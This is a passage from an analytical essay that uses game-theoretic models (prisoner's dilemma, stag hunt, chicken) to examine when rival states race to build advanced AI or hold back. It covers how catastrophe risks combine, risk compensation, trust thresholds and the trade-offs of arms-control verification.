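In the model, the number determines both how dangerous racing is and how much faster it makes a state. So a state that takes a 30 per cent risk gets twice the speed boost of one that takes a 15 per cent risk. The table shows the two thresholds for C with this link and without it, where the boost stays at its original size. In both cases, W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

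| Risk if the winner raced | Thresholds if more risk brings more speed | Thresholds if the boost in speed is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 and 5.2 | 6.8 and 32 |
| 10% | 2.2 and 6.7 | 2.9 and 15 |
| 15% | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 and 21 | 0.3 and 3.1 |

If racing adds a risk of only 5 per cent but still brings the full boost in speed, a catastrophe must be more than four times as bad as in the original case for mutual restraint to be stable. When risk and speed are linked, a higher risk makes mutual restraint easier to sustain but unilateral restraint harder, because a reckless rival is also more likely to win. There are three games for equally capable states regardless of the 15 per cent figure, but the boundaries between them depend on it.

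Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. Over 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and 61 per cent of Americans polled by Reuters/Ipsos that year thought AI threatened humanity. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, and several governments set up AI safety institutes.

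This is better evidence of concern among researchers and the public than of what a government would give up to avoid the danger. Signing a declaration requires giving up little. Official concern can also fade. The paper cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The paper concludes that competition still dominates relations between the leading powers.

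### Why a larger disaster might not deter anyone

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He compares the payoff for deploying AGI first with the payoff for letting the rival do so. Let V be the value of AGI to the winner, I the cost of deploying it, and π the probability that it is safe. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

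leader: πV − (1 − π)C − I

follower: −(1 − π)C.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)C, is the same in both lines, so the state prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. (Tan writes D for what is C here.)

Suppose V = 100, I = 10 and π = 0.6.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading | Prize needed for the leader to break even |
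|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | −40 | 50 | 83 |
| 200 | −30 | −80 | 50 | 150 |
| 1,000 | −350 | −400 | 50 | 683 |

Leading is better than following by 50 in every row. But when C is 200 or 1,000, the leader expects to lose by deploying. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes large enough to make leading better than following but too small to make deployment worthwhile in itself. In this example, the range is 17 to 150 when C is 200 and 17 to 683 when C is 1,000. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which states deploy AGI at an expected loss.

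Commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, describes the US and Chinese governments as knowing that the technology is unsafe but fearing even more that the other will get it first.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which the harm from war does discourage a first strike. In his nuclear example, a state that waits survives and gets a payoff of 0, so the expected harm from war lowers only the payoff of attacking. In his AI example, a state that waits still suffers if the leader's system fails.

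But the rival behaves differently in the two examples. The nuclear state can wait safely because its rival is also waiting, whereas the AI state waits while its rival deploys. Tan's justification is that a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, which gives its rival a reason to wait, but a state that has lost the AI race may have no way to punish the winner. Even so, the difference in results comes from the rival's assumed behavior as well as from the technology.

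Fear of losing control can even encourage a race if each state thinks its own project is the safer one. Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 60 per cent chance. The advantage of leading is then 60 + 0.1C, which is 80 if C = 200 and 160 if C = 1,000. Tan calls the 0.1C term the "saviour premium". Both governments could believe their own system is safer, although at least one would be wrong, and each would then think it was protecting the world by rushing.

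### Can both states still hold back?

Tan's calculation corresponds to comparing P with S, where someone will deploy a dangerous system either way and a state decides whether to compete or let its rival win. Abraham and colleagues also compare T with R to ask whether a state would start a race if its rival held back. In that comparison, c counts in full.

Tan's example becomes either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on C, if we add an outcome in which nobody deploys AGI. Suppose this outcome is worth 0 and, if both states rush, each has an even chance of leading. With C = 100, the payoffs are T = 10, R = 0, P = −15 and S = −40, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With C = 200, they are R = 0, T = −30, P = −55 and S = −80, which is a stag hunt. The game changes at C = 125, which is also where the leader starts to expect a loss and the suicide region begins. States in the suicide region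 are therefore in the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt, and a better equilibrium exists if both can still hold back.

What matters is that nobody deploys a *dangerous* system. In Katzke and Futerman's account, nobody builds superintelligence at all, while in the RAND model one state can reach AGI by the slower, safer route. Tan attributes his disagreement with RAND to timing. He says RAND describes the choice before a race begins, whereas he describes a race already under way, in which each state assumes the other will accelerate.

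Mutual restraint is still possible after a race has begun if the rival is racing only because it expects to be overtaken. It is not possible if the rival has already deployed its system or if nothing could persuade it to wait. Tan notes that the United States and China accelerated AI development in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning about catastrophe. This fits his model, but it also fits a stag hunt in which neither side trusts the other, and a prisoner's dilemma between governments that think the danger is small.

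It may also be hard to keep waiting because, in Tan's model, a state gains from waiting only if its rival waits too. Tan assumes that the chance of a safe AGI after τ years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ). If λ = 0.2, this is 63 per cent after five years and 86 per cent after ten. With V = 100, I = 10 and C = 200, two states that both deploy after five years, with an even chance of leading, each have an expected payoff of −47. If both wait ten years, the expected payoff rises to 11 each, ignoring any losses from delay.

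However, suppose they agree to wait exactly ten years. A state that deployed one day early would get about 49, instead of an even chance of 49 or −27. Its rival would foresee this and want to deploy a day before that, and so on. A fixed end date can therefore undermine an agreement that both states want, unless they can detect early deployment in time to stop it or agree to share the prize.

The disagreement affects predictions about what would happen after a serious accident that people survived. Suppose the accident raised both governments' estimate of C from 100 to 200. Tan predicts that this "warning shot" would not slow the race by itself, because the advantage of leading over following would still be 50. If each government thought its own project was safer than its rival's, the accident could even speed up the race.

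But if the rival is holding back, the same accident changes the payoff for deploying alone from 10 to −30, which is worse than the 0 from mutual restraint. This change would remove the temptation to start a race and give two states already racing a stable alternative. Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases in which a recognised danger helped rivals restrain themselves. They add that rivals need a common view of the danger and a way to check each other's conduct. Two governments frightened by an accident might keep racing if neither could see how the other had reacted.

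## How do the risks of separate AI projects combine, and when is the result chicken?

How a state should respond to a racing rival depends on how the risks of separate projects combine. The RAND model and the model of Roussel and colleagues rest on different assumptions about this, so they can lead to opposite recommendations.

Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods, which benefit everyone, including people who did not help provide them. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compares three rules for combining separate contributions into a total. Suppose two states put 8 and 3 units of effort into safety. Under the sum rule, the total is 11. Under the weakest-link rule, it is 3, as with a sea wall that several landowners maintain, where water comes in at the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, it is 8, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine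 and only one needs to succeed. If the more careful state raises its effort from 8 to 9, the total rises under the sum and best-shot rules but stays at 3 under the weakest-link rule.

AI safety may follow the weakest-link rule, because an uncontrolled system built in one country could harm all the others, however careful they had been. Safety research is closer to a best-shot good, since one laboratory's discovery can help everyone. But the discovery protects the world only if the least careful project uses it.

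Hirshleifer found that people neglect best-shot goods most, sum goods less, and weakest-link goods least. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern in the laboratory. People neglect weakest-link goods least because they can't count on others to make up for their own neglect. However, a state that neglects AI safety may win the race as well as save effort, whereas a landowner who neglects the sea wall only saves some work.

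### What does a second racer add?

Abraham and colleagues mention that the danger might be greater if both states raced, but they do not work out the result. Let c₁ be the expected loss to each state if only one races, and c₂ the expected loss to each if both do. The payoffs in the running example become R = 6, T = 8 − c₁, P = 6 − c₂ and S = 4 − c₁.

Racing still improves a state's position by k = 2 whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, racing adds a danger of c₁. If the rival is already racing, joining in adds only c₂ − c₁. Which game the two states are playing depends on whether each of these amounts is more or less than 2.

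| | Joining a race adds less than 2 (c₂ − c₁ < 2) | Joining a race adds more than 2 (c₂ − c₁ > 2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing alone costs less than 2 (c₁ < 2)** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| **Racing alone costs more than 2 (c₁ > 2)** | Stag hunt | Harmony |

In the original model c₂ equals c₁, so joining a race adds no danger and only the left-hand column is possible.

People who agree about the danger of a single project can therefore still disagree about which game the rivals are playing. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a meeting in October 2026 about whether to let AI systems design their own successors. Some participants saw the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but others disagreed. To settle the question, they would have needed to know how much danger a second project adds, as well as how dangerous a single project is.

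### Does the race end when somebody wins?

Suppose a racing project causes a disaster with probability q, a disaster does damage D to each state, and a restrained project is safe. If the race ends when one side builds the first powerful AI, only the winner's risk counts. A lone racer wins three times in four, so each state's expected damage is c₁ = 0.75qD. If both race, the winner is certain to be a racer, so the expected damage rises by 0.25qD to c₂ = qD.

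If both states deploy their systems, either system can cause the disaster. When the risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − q)². The expected loss from one racer is c₁ = qD, and a second racer adds q(1 − q)D. But if both systems have the same flaw, they may fail together, and the second racer then adds no risk. In that case, a state whose rival is racing faces the same danger whether or not it races too, so the danger doesn't affect its choice, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

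For q = 0.1, the game depends on D as follows. Between the two thresholds it is a stag hunt.

| How the risks combine | Prisoner's dilemma if D is below | Harmony if D is above |
|---|---|---|
| The race ends with the first powerful AI | 26.7 | 80 |
| Both deploy, with independent risks | 20 | 22.2 |
| Both deploy, with the same flaw | 20 | Never |

Similar training methods or copying a rival's model could give two projects the same flaw. Neither state could then lower the danger by stopping on its own. If the risks are independent, stopping unilaterally is worthwhile when the possible disaster is large enough.

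A winner can end the race only if it can stop others from deploying their own systems, which requires a nearly decisive lead. If a lead is decisive, k is large and a second racer adds relatively little danger, and both effects favour racing. Otherwise, k is small and both projects will probably deploy their systems, which makes restraint easier as long as the two projects do not share a flaw.

Ending the race can also prevent a rival's accident. Suppose a state gives its own racing project a 5 per cent chance of disaster and its rival's a 20 per cent chance. If it holds back while the rival races, the rival wins three times in four and the overall chance of disaster is 15 per cent. If it races too, each side wins half the time and the chance falls to 12.5 per cent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* identifies the same motive for deploying a risky technology early. The motive disappears if both sides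 will deploy anyway, because another risky project then only adds danger.

The danger may instead depend on whichever system is most advanced. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that rises or stays the same as that gap widens. The trailing firm adds no risk.

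In this model, a firm that gets ahead can reduce the danger by pausing until safety research or its rival catches up. If the firms instead had to choose once and for all, a firm tied with a racing rival could not reduce the danger by stopping. At low levels of risk, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, racing and a slower, paced approach are both equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. When the risk is high, a firm would not keep racing once its rival had stopped, so its rival can stop without being left behind. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

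### Why do independent risks never produce chicken?

Independent risks can produce the other three games, depending on q and D.

| Risk per project (q) | Loss from disaster (D) | c₁ | c₂ − c₁ | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 6 | 7 | 4.1 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 6 | −1 | −3.9 | −5 | Stag hunt |
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 3.6 | 6 | 4 | −1.6 | 0 | Harmony |

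In chicken, c₁ is below k and c₂ − c₁ is above k, so the second racer must add more danger than the first. If the risks are independent, the second racer adds only (1 − q) times as much danger as the first, so no values of q and D can produce chicken. The same is true if the race ends with the first powerful AI. In the running example, the second racer then adds a third as much danger as the first.

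The stag hunt in the table probably overstates the case for joining a race when the rival's project is almost certain to cause a disaster. Joining looks worthwhile there because the state has little left to lose. But the payoffs are calculated by subtracting the expected loss from the full value of the prize, and a serious disaster would probably destroy the prize too.

Suppose a disaster leaves no prize and gives each state −4, 10 below the payoff from mutual restraint. If q = 0.9 and the rival races, a state that also races has a 1 per cent chance that both systems are safe, in which case it gets an average of 6, so its expected payoff is −3.9. If it holds back, it has a 10 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and getting an average of 4, so its expected payoff is −3.2. Holding back is therefore better, and the game is harmony. A government that expects its rival's project to cause a disaster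 also has little to gain from beating it, since there would probably be no prize to win.

With these losses and independent risks, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below 16.7 per cent, a stag hunt between 16.7 and 20 per cent, and harmony above 20 per cent. Chicken is still impossible. But if the two systems share a flaw, joining the race when q is 90 per cent gives −3.0 instead of −3.2, so the game is still a stag hunt.

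### Accidents that need two racers

Chicken is possible when the rivalry makes each project more dangerous. For example, *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes how automated systems that two armed forces use to analyse threats could react to each other unexpectedly and start an accidental "flash war", much as automated trading programs have caused sudden market crashes. Competition could also lead each state to drop safety tests it would have kept if its rival were moving slowly.

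Suppose a project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster if only one state races, but each project has a 20 per cent chance if both race. With D = 20, c₁ is 0.05 × 20 = 1. If both race, the chance that at least one project causes a disaster is 1 − 0.8² = 36 per cent, so c₂ is 0.36 × 20 = 7.2. The payoffs are as follows, with the state's own payoff first.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
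|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **State races** | 7, 3 | −1.2, −1.2 |

This game is chicken because a state gains 1 by racing if its rival holds back, but loses 4.2 by joining a rival that is already racing. It would still be chicken with a much smaller increase in risk, as long as the risk per project rises from 5 per cent to more than 7.8 per cent when both race.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety scenarios based on standard games, uses chicken for brinkmanship and the prisoner's dilemma for races to build new capabilities. In one of its prisoner's dilemmas, two states decide whether to limit lethal autonomous weapons. If both accelerate, they face a constant risk of misfires, but each is less vulnerable than if only its rival had the weapons. If misfires between two autonomous forces were dangerous enough, each state would prefer being the only one without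 the weapons to both having them, and the game would be chicken.

A stronger fear of dominance can turn chicken back into a prisoner's dilemma. In the example above, joining a race adds 6.2 to the expected loss, so a state will join once k exceeds 6.2. With x = 0.25, this happens when the gap between first and second place exceeds 24.8, that is, when B falls below −14.8. Two governments could therefore both race, despite knowing that racing together was especially dangerous, if each thought second place was disastrous.

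### Who gives way?

In the two equilibria where one state gives way, the racer gets 7 and the other gets 3, so each state would prefer to be the racer. Both equilibria also carry a 5 per cent risk of disaster, because one state is still racing.

If neither state knows which of them will give way, they may behave as if choosing at random. In this mixed equilibrium, each state races just often enough that its rival does equally well by racing or holding back. If the rival races with probability p, a state's expected payoff is 6 − 3p from holding back and 7 − 8.2p from racing. The two payoffs are equal when p is about 19 per cent.

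Both states then race together 3.7 per cent of the time, and exactly one races 31 per cent of the time. The chance of disaster is about 2.9 per cent, which is lower than when one state is certain to race, because both hold back nearly two thirds of the time. Each state expects a payoff of 5.4, less than the 6 from mutual restraint. If the payoff from mutual racing were −20 instead of −1.2, each would race only 4 per cent of the time.

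A state can do better by committing to race before its rival chooses. In the example, a state that commits first gets 7 because its rival's best reply is to hold back. The usual illustration is a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver watches. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) made the general point that giving up the freedom to retreat can strengthen a bargaining position.

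An AI power might commit to racing by making a large investment that it cannot recover, or by passing a law that removes the government's authority to delay a project. Announcing an intention to race is a weaker commitment, because the government can change its mind. The rival must also learn of the commitment before making its own. If both states commit at the same time, each gets a payoff of −1.2.

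States can also pressure each other by gradually raising the shared risk until one backs down, which is called brinkmanship. A government might drop one safety requirement after another to convince its rival that it will not stop. But each step could cause an accident even if neither side wanted to go any further.

Committing to race backfires in a stag hunt. In the original example with c = 3, a rival that sees a state commit to racing will race too, and both get 3. If the state visibly commits to restraint instead, its rival will also hold back, and both get 6. A government that mistakes a stag hunt for chicken could start a race by trying to intimidate its rival.

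### More than two states

When the risks are independent, the total risk rises quickly as more states race. If each project has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 per cent with two racers, 23 per cent with five and 40 per cent with ten. If the race ended with the first powerful AI, the risk would stay at 5 per cent however many states joined, unless competition led them to take fewer precautions.

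Each state also has a reason to ignore most of the harm it might cause. Suppose there are ten states, each would lose 30 in a disaster, and racing improves a state's position by 2. A lone racer loses 1.5 on average from the added danger, so racing is worthwhile for it, but the other nine states lose a total of 13.5 on average. If all ten race, their gains in position cancel out and each expects to lose 12. With only two states racing, each would expect to lose 2.9.

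The first states to stop racing reduce the danger least. If ten states are racing and each project independently has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the first state to stop lowers the total risk by 3.2 percentage points and the last lowers it by 5. If all the projects share a flaw, the danger stays the same until the last state stops, and then disappears. A partial agreement may therefore achieve little even if it includes most of the states building advanced AI.

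The number of states close to the lead can also affect the risk. In the three-state version of the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the safest race has one leader and two laggards if enmity is fairly low or the laggards' technology is unlikely to win. If enmity is high and the laggards' technology is quite likely to win, the safest race is a three-way tie. Between these cases, the safest race can have two leaders and one laggard. The paper conjectures that more competitors would add to the risk in a close race, because each would have less hope of winning if it waited for a safe version.

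### Can safer AI increase the danger?

If states hold back because racing is dangerous, making AI safer can lead them to race. Suppose D = 40 and the risks are independent. With q = 10 per cent, the game is harmony and neither state races. If researchers reduce q to 4 per cent, the expected loss from racing alone is 1.6, and joining a race adds an expected loss of about 1.5. Both are below 2, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and both states race.

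The total chance of disaster rises from zero to 7.8 per cent, and each state's payoff falls from 6 to 2.9. Once both states are racing, further progress helps. If q falls to 1 per cent, the chance of disaster falls to 2 per cent and each state's payoff rises to 5.2.

This is an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risks because a safety measure has made each one smaller. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, finds that risk compensation can weaken or even reverse the benefits of safety improvements when states are not yet using the riskiest technologies.

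In their model, two states gradually learn more about a new technology. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster.

A 2022 draft of *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives an example in which one state starts ahead and enmity is 0.3, so losing is 0.3 times as bad as a disaster. If each use of the most powerful version has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, both states can wait at first, and both use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard still waits, but if it catches up, both use the most powerful version. Below about 17 per cent, both always use the most powerful version. Reducing the risk of each use from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore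 make a disaster more likely overall.

The exact thresholds depend on the draft's illustrative figures and on its assumption that states reach the safest equilibrium available. When enmity is greater, states use the most powerful version even if it is riskier, so making that version safer is more likely to help. The draft suggests that researchers might sometimes wait to share partial safety advances until they can reduce the risk substantially, but warns against treating this as a general rule.

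Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research favours pacing. This is compatible with the result above because the two findings concern different kinds of progress. If a partial fix makes reckless development less dangerous, a state has less reason to hold back. If researchers are steadily making more advanced systems safe, a firm that pauses can resume sooner without adding risk, so it loses less by waiting. However, racing remains an equilibrium in their model even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI capabilities can.

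## How much trust does mutual restraint require?

In a stag hunt, each state wants to do what its rival does but has to choose before it knows what that is. It loses R − T if it races while its rival holds back, and P − S if it holds back while its rival races. The larger the second loss is relative to the first, the more confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before it does so itself.

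Suppose it thinks its rival will show restraint with probability q. Restraint is better on average if q(R − T) is greater than (1 − q)(P − S), which means that q must exceed

(P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

With k = 2 and c = 3, the payoffs in the running example are R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 1. A state gives up 1 point if it races when its rival holds back, and 2 points if it holds back when its rival races. It therefore needs to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. In general, R − T is c − k and P − S is k, so the threshold is k/c.

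| Catastrophe cost (c) | Confidence needed if k = 2 | Confidence needed if k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 4 | 50% | Even certainty is not enough |
| 8 | 25% | 50% |
| 20 | 10% | 20% |

Fear of a rival's dominance raises k, and fear of losing control of AI raises c. The trust that restraint requires depends on the ratio of k to c, so if both double, the state needs as much trust as before.

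With a misprint corrected, Katzke and Futerman's payoffs are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. These give a threshold of 1/9, or 11 per cent, so a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race. The figure comes from an illustrative table and is not an estimate for real governments. Katzke and Futerman argue that the confidence needed falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. In the running example that gap is c, so they are right as long as k stays the same. But if k rises from 2 to 6 while c rises from 4 to 8, the gap doubles and the threshold still rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If decisive AI is also dangerous AI, as they argue, k and c will probably rise together.

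### How a small doubt can start a race

Confidence is fragile because the rival is also trying to guess what the state will do. Jervis points out that when a hunter in Rousseau's stag hunt says he suspects someone will leave, the others become more likely to leave, which gives him a better reason to leave too.

Suppose each state thinks the other is equally likely to race or show restraint. Game theorists call an equilibrium "risk dominant" if its strategy does better on average at those odds. With c = 3, restraint averages 3.5 and racing averages 4, so the mutual race is risk dominant, even though each state would get twice as much from mutual restraint as from a mutual race. Restraint becomes risk dominant only when c exceeds 2k, which is 4 in this example.

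One reason to use even odds comes from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), in which the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that players can end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium merely because each is slightly unsure of the payoffs. Suppose each government's estimate of c may be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. A government with an estimate of 2.05 needs to be 98 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. But the rival's own estimate may be below 2, in which case the rival will race whatever it expects. If all errors are equally likely, and the government had no earlier view about c, the chance of that is 28 per cent. The government can therefore be at most 72 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, so it races.

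The same reasoning rules out restraint for every estimate up to about 2.13. A government whose estimate is 2.2 must then worry that its rival's estimate is 2.1. That rival would race because it worries about facing a government with an estimate below 2, so the first government races too. The argument repeats for higher estimates, up to 4. A government could therefore be sure that c was close to 3.5, know that its rival was also sure, and still race.

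Above 4, the argument supports restraint only if, at some possible level of danger, a state would hold back even against a racing rival. The model of Roussel and colleagues has such a level, so confidence in restraint can spread from it to lower levels of danger. The RAND model has no such level, so two states could still race however large c was.

In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström modeled doubt about a rival's character. Almost every government in their model prefers mutual restraint, but each faces a small chance that its rival would arm in any case. Under some conditions, that small chance makes an arms race certain.

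Suppose, in the running example, that each government knows its own c but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.9. A rival whose c is below 2 will always race, and the chance of facing one is 5 per cent. Because of that chance, governments with c below about 2.1 race as well, which raises the proportion that race to 10 per cent. The higher risk frightens more governments into racing, and the proportion climbs to 16, 25, 38 and 66 per cent before it reaches 100, even though 95 per cent of possible governments would have kept an agreement if they had trusted it.

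Whether restraint collapses depends on how many governments are close to changing their minds. If c ranges from 1.8 to 5.8, 5 per cent of governments would again race in any case, but racing can stop spreading at about 11 per cent because most of the others fear disaster too much to follow. Baliga and Sjöström also found that talk before the decision, even if it does not itself change the payoffs, can make an arms race very unlikely when governments that would race in any case are rare enough.

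Each government in this example needs to know how much danger its rival sees. It can't learn that from evidence that the rival is reliably rational, because every government here is rational. Katzke and Futerman suggest, by contrast, that two rivals could establish trust just by showing each other that they are reliably rational.

### Jervis's two conditions

Even states that want only to be safe can give each other reason for distrust, a problem known as the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could protect its shipping, but a navy of that size could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. According to Jervis, the dilemma gets worse when leaders do not understand it. They assume that their rival knows their weapons are defensive, so they take its objections as proof that it is planning an attack.

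Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own, and defence has it when the reverse is true.

A stronger defence makes a lead less useful to the leader and less harmful to everyone else, so T falls and S rises. In the original prisoner's dilemma with c = 1, the payoffs were T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3. Suppose better defences lower the value of coming first from 10 to 7 and raise the value of coming second from 2 to 5. R and P do not change, but T falls to 5.5 and S rises to 4.5. The game is now a stag hunt, and a state will hold back if it is more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will too.

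When attack has the advantage, T rises and S falls. P may also fall, because two heavily armed states that each gain by striking first are more likely to go to war. If P fell from 5 to 2 in the original game while S stayed at 3, the game would become chicken, a possibility Jervis notes.

If states can recognise preparations for attack, a cautious state gets a warning. Suppose it has a three in four chance of noticing that its rival has started racing early enough to join in with no disadvantage. In the original game, a state that starts racing alone gets 7 a quarter of the time and 5 otherwise, an average of 5.5. Its rival, which starts by holding back, gets 3 a quarter of the time and 5 otherwise, an average of 4.5. These are the same payoffs as with better defences. Recognisable defences also raise q directly, because a state that only wants to be safe can buy weapons that would be of little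 use to an aggressor.

Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: a state that protects itself threatens others | The dilemma remains, but states may all be able to feel secure at once |
| **States can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible, and others get a warning | Doubly stable |

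European leaders before 1914 behaved as if they were in the doubly dangerous world. They expected a short war that the attacker would win, so each side felt pressure to move first. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if they had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

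Nuclear missiles on submarines come close to the doubly stable world. They can destroy cities in retaliation but are of little use for finding and sinking the other side's submarines, so each side can build more without weakening the other's deterrent.

Governments can sometimes improve the conditions for restraint by agreement. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. This made an attack across the ocean harder for both, which lowered the payoff for defecting against a restrained rival (T) and raised the payoff for showing restraint when the rival defects (S).

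### Which of these worlds does AI resemble?

It is still unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in cyber conflict. Defenders can search their own code for flaws before they release it, but they have to repair every important copy, and an attacker may need only one they missed. Attackers also have a reason to strike early, since a flaw loses its value once the defender finds it. The balance may differ between a well-funded laboratory and an old hospital network.

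The AI race depends most on whether an attack could take away something a state cannot survive without. Jervis thought nuclear deterrence had the same effect as a strong defence, because each side could be secure at modest cost and neither gained by striking first. If AI broke that deterrence, attack would have the advantage between the great powers.

The trust required also depends on how long a state can safely wait. In the debate over whether the United States should rush to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. They disagreed about S, the payoff to a state that holds back while its rival cheats, and the argument over AI is similar. A government can accept the risk of being cheated if it thinks it could copy a rival's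 breakthrough within months, but not if it expects AI to start improving itself rapidly. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to sprint is greatest when the two states are nearly level, because a small gain in speed is then most likely to decide the result.

For AI, Jervis's other condition is whether states can tell a sprint from ordinary work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on lessons from arms control, notes that a large training cluster needs thousands of advanced chips, cooling equipment and a lot of power. But the same cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley cites Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of missile silos, which are large and have one purpose, with biotechnology, where a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a weapon. He puts AI computing between the two.

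Safety work is not a reliable sign of restraint either. A method that makes a model follow instructions more dependably also makes it more useful, so a state racing to develop AI might fund the same research. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about superintelligence, because they expect a project to build it would need the very largest data centres. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use far less computing power.

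AI therefore seems closer to the row of Jervis's table in which states cannot tell defence from offence. Its column depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, which researchers do not yet know.

### What inspection can do

Verification means checking whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Katzke and Futerman distinguish it from a binding commitment, which changes a state's payoffs by making it costly to break a promise. Verification changes q but not the payoffs. They doubt that any penalty could be large enough to bind a state that thinks its survival is at stake, so they put more hope in verification.

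Suppose a government is 50 per cent confident that its rival is holding back, and inspectors would catch a racing rival 60 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the government's confidence rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 71 per cent. With c = 3, that is enough for the government to hold back too, even though inspectors would miss a racing rival 40 per cent of the time. The table shows how good an inspection has to be if k = 2 and inspectors never accuse an innocent rival.

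| Confidence before the inspection | Detection rate needed, c = 3 | Detection rate needed, c = 4 | Detection rate needed, c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 83% | 67% | 0% |
| 10% | 94% | 89% | 67% |

The more the two states fear a shared disaster, the cruder the inspection can be. But if c is below k, no inspection will help, because neither state would hold back even if it were certain that its rival would.

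One state's private reassurance is not enough. If Washington's spies find that Beijing is holding back, but Beijing doesn't know that Washington has learned this, Beijing may still expect Washington to race. Abraham and colleagues therefore call for ways to share information as well as check commitments, so that the two sides have common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other is reassured and knows that the other knows it. Joint inspections can provide this, but spying usually can't.

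Verification can also change the payoffs if it detects a sprint while the other state still has time to respond, as in the early-warning example. How quickly it must detect the sprint depends on what the other state can do in response.

### When inspection reveals too much

Inspections could remove the fear of secret cheating, but they can also expose a state's military secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use this trade-off to explain why states seldom agree to them. In their model, an agreement must give the inspecting state a good enough chance of catching a cheat without costing the inspected state too much military advantage through what else the inspectors see. A visit to check that a base has no banned missiles may also show how best to attack the base. If the inspectors learn enough, their own government may be tempted to break the agreement and use the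 information.

Suppose satellites would catch 40 per cent of sprints and reveal nothing else, while inspectors inside the data centres would catch 90 per cent but reveal secrets worth 4 points. With c = 3 and an initial confidence of 25 per cent, a government needs a detection rate of 83 per cent, so satellites are not enough. But its rival will refuse the inspectors, because it would lose 4 points in secrets and gain only 3 by moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint. Both states therefore race, although each would have kept the agreement if it had been sure the other would.

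With c = 8, the government would need no inspection, and the largest loss from leaked secrets that a state might accept would rise from 3 points to 8. A greater shared danger therefore makes both requirements easier to meet. Katzke and Futerman rely on this when they argue that states would tolerate some leakage to prevent a race to superintelligence.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. The inspections never reassured other countries, and that failure contributed to the 2003 war.

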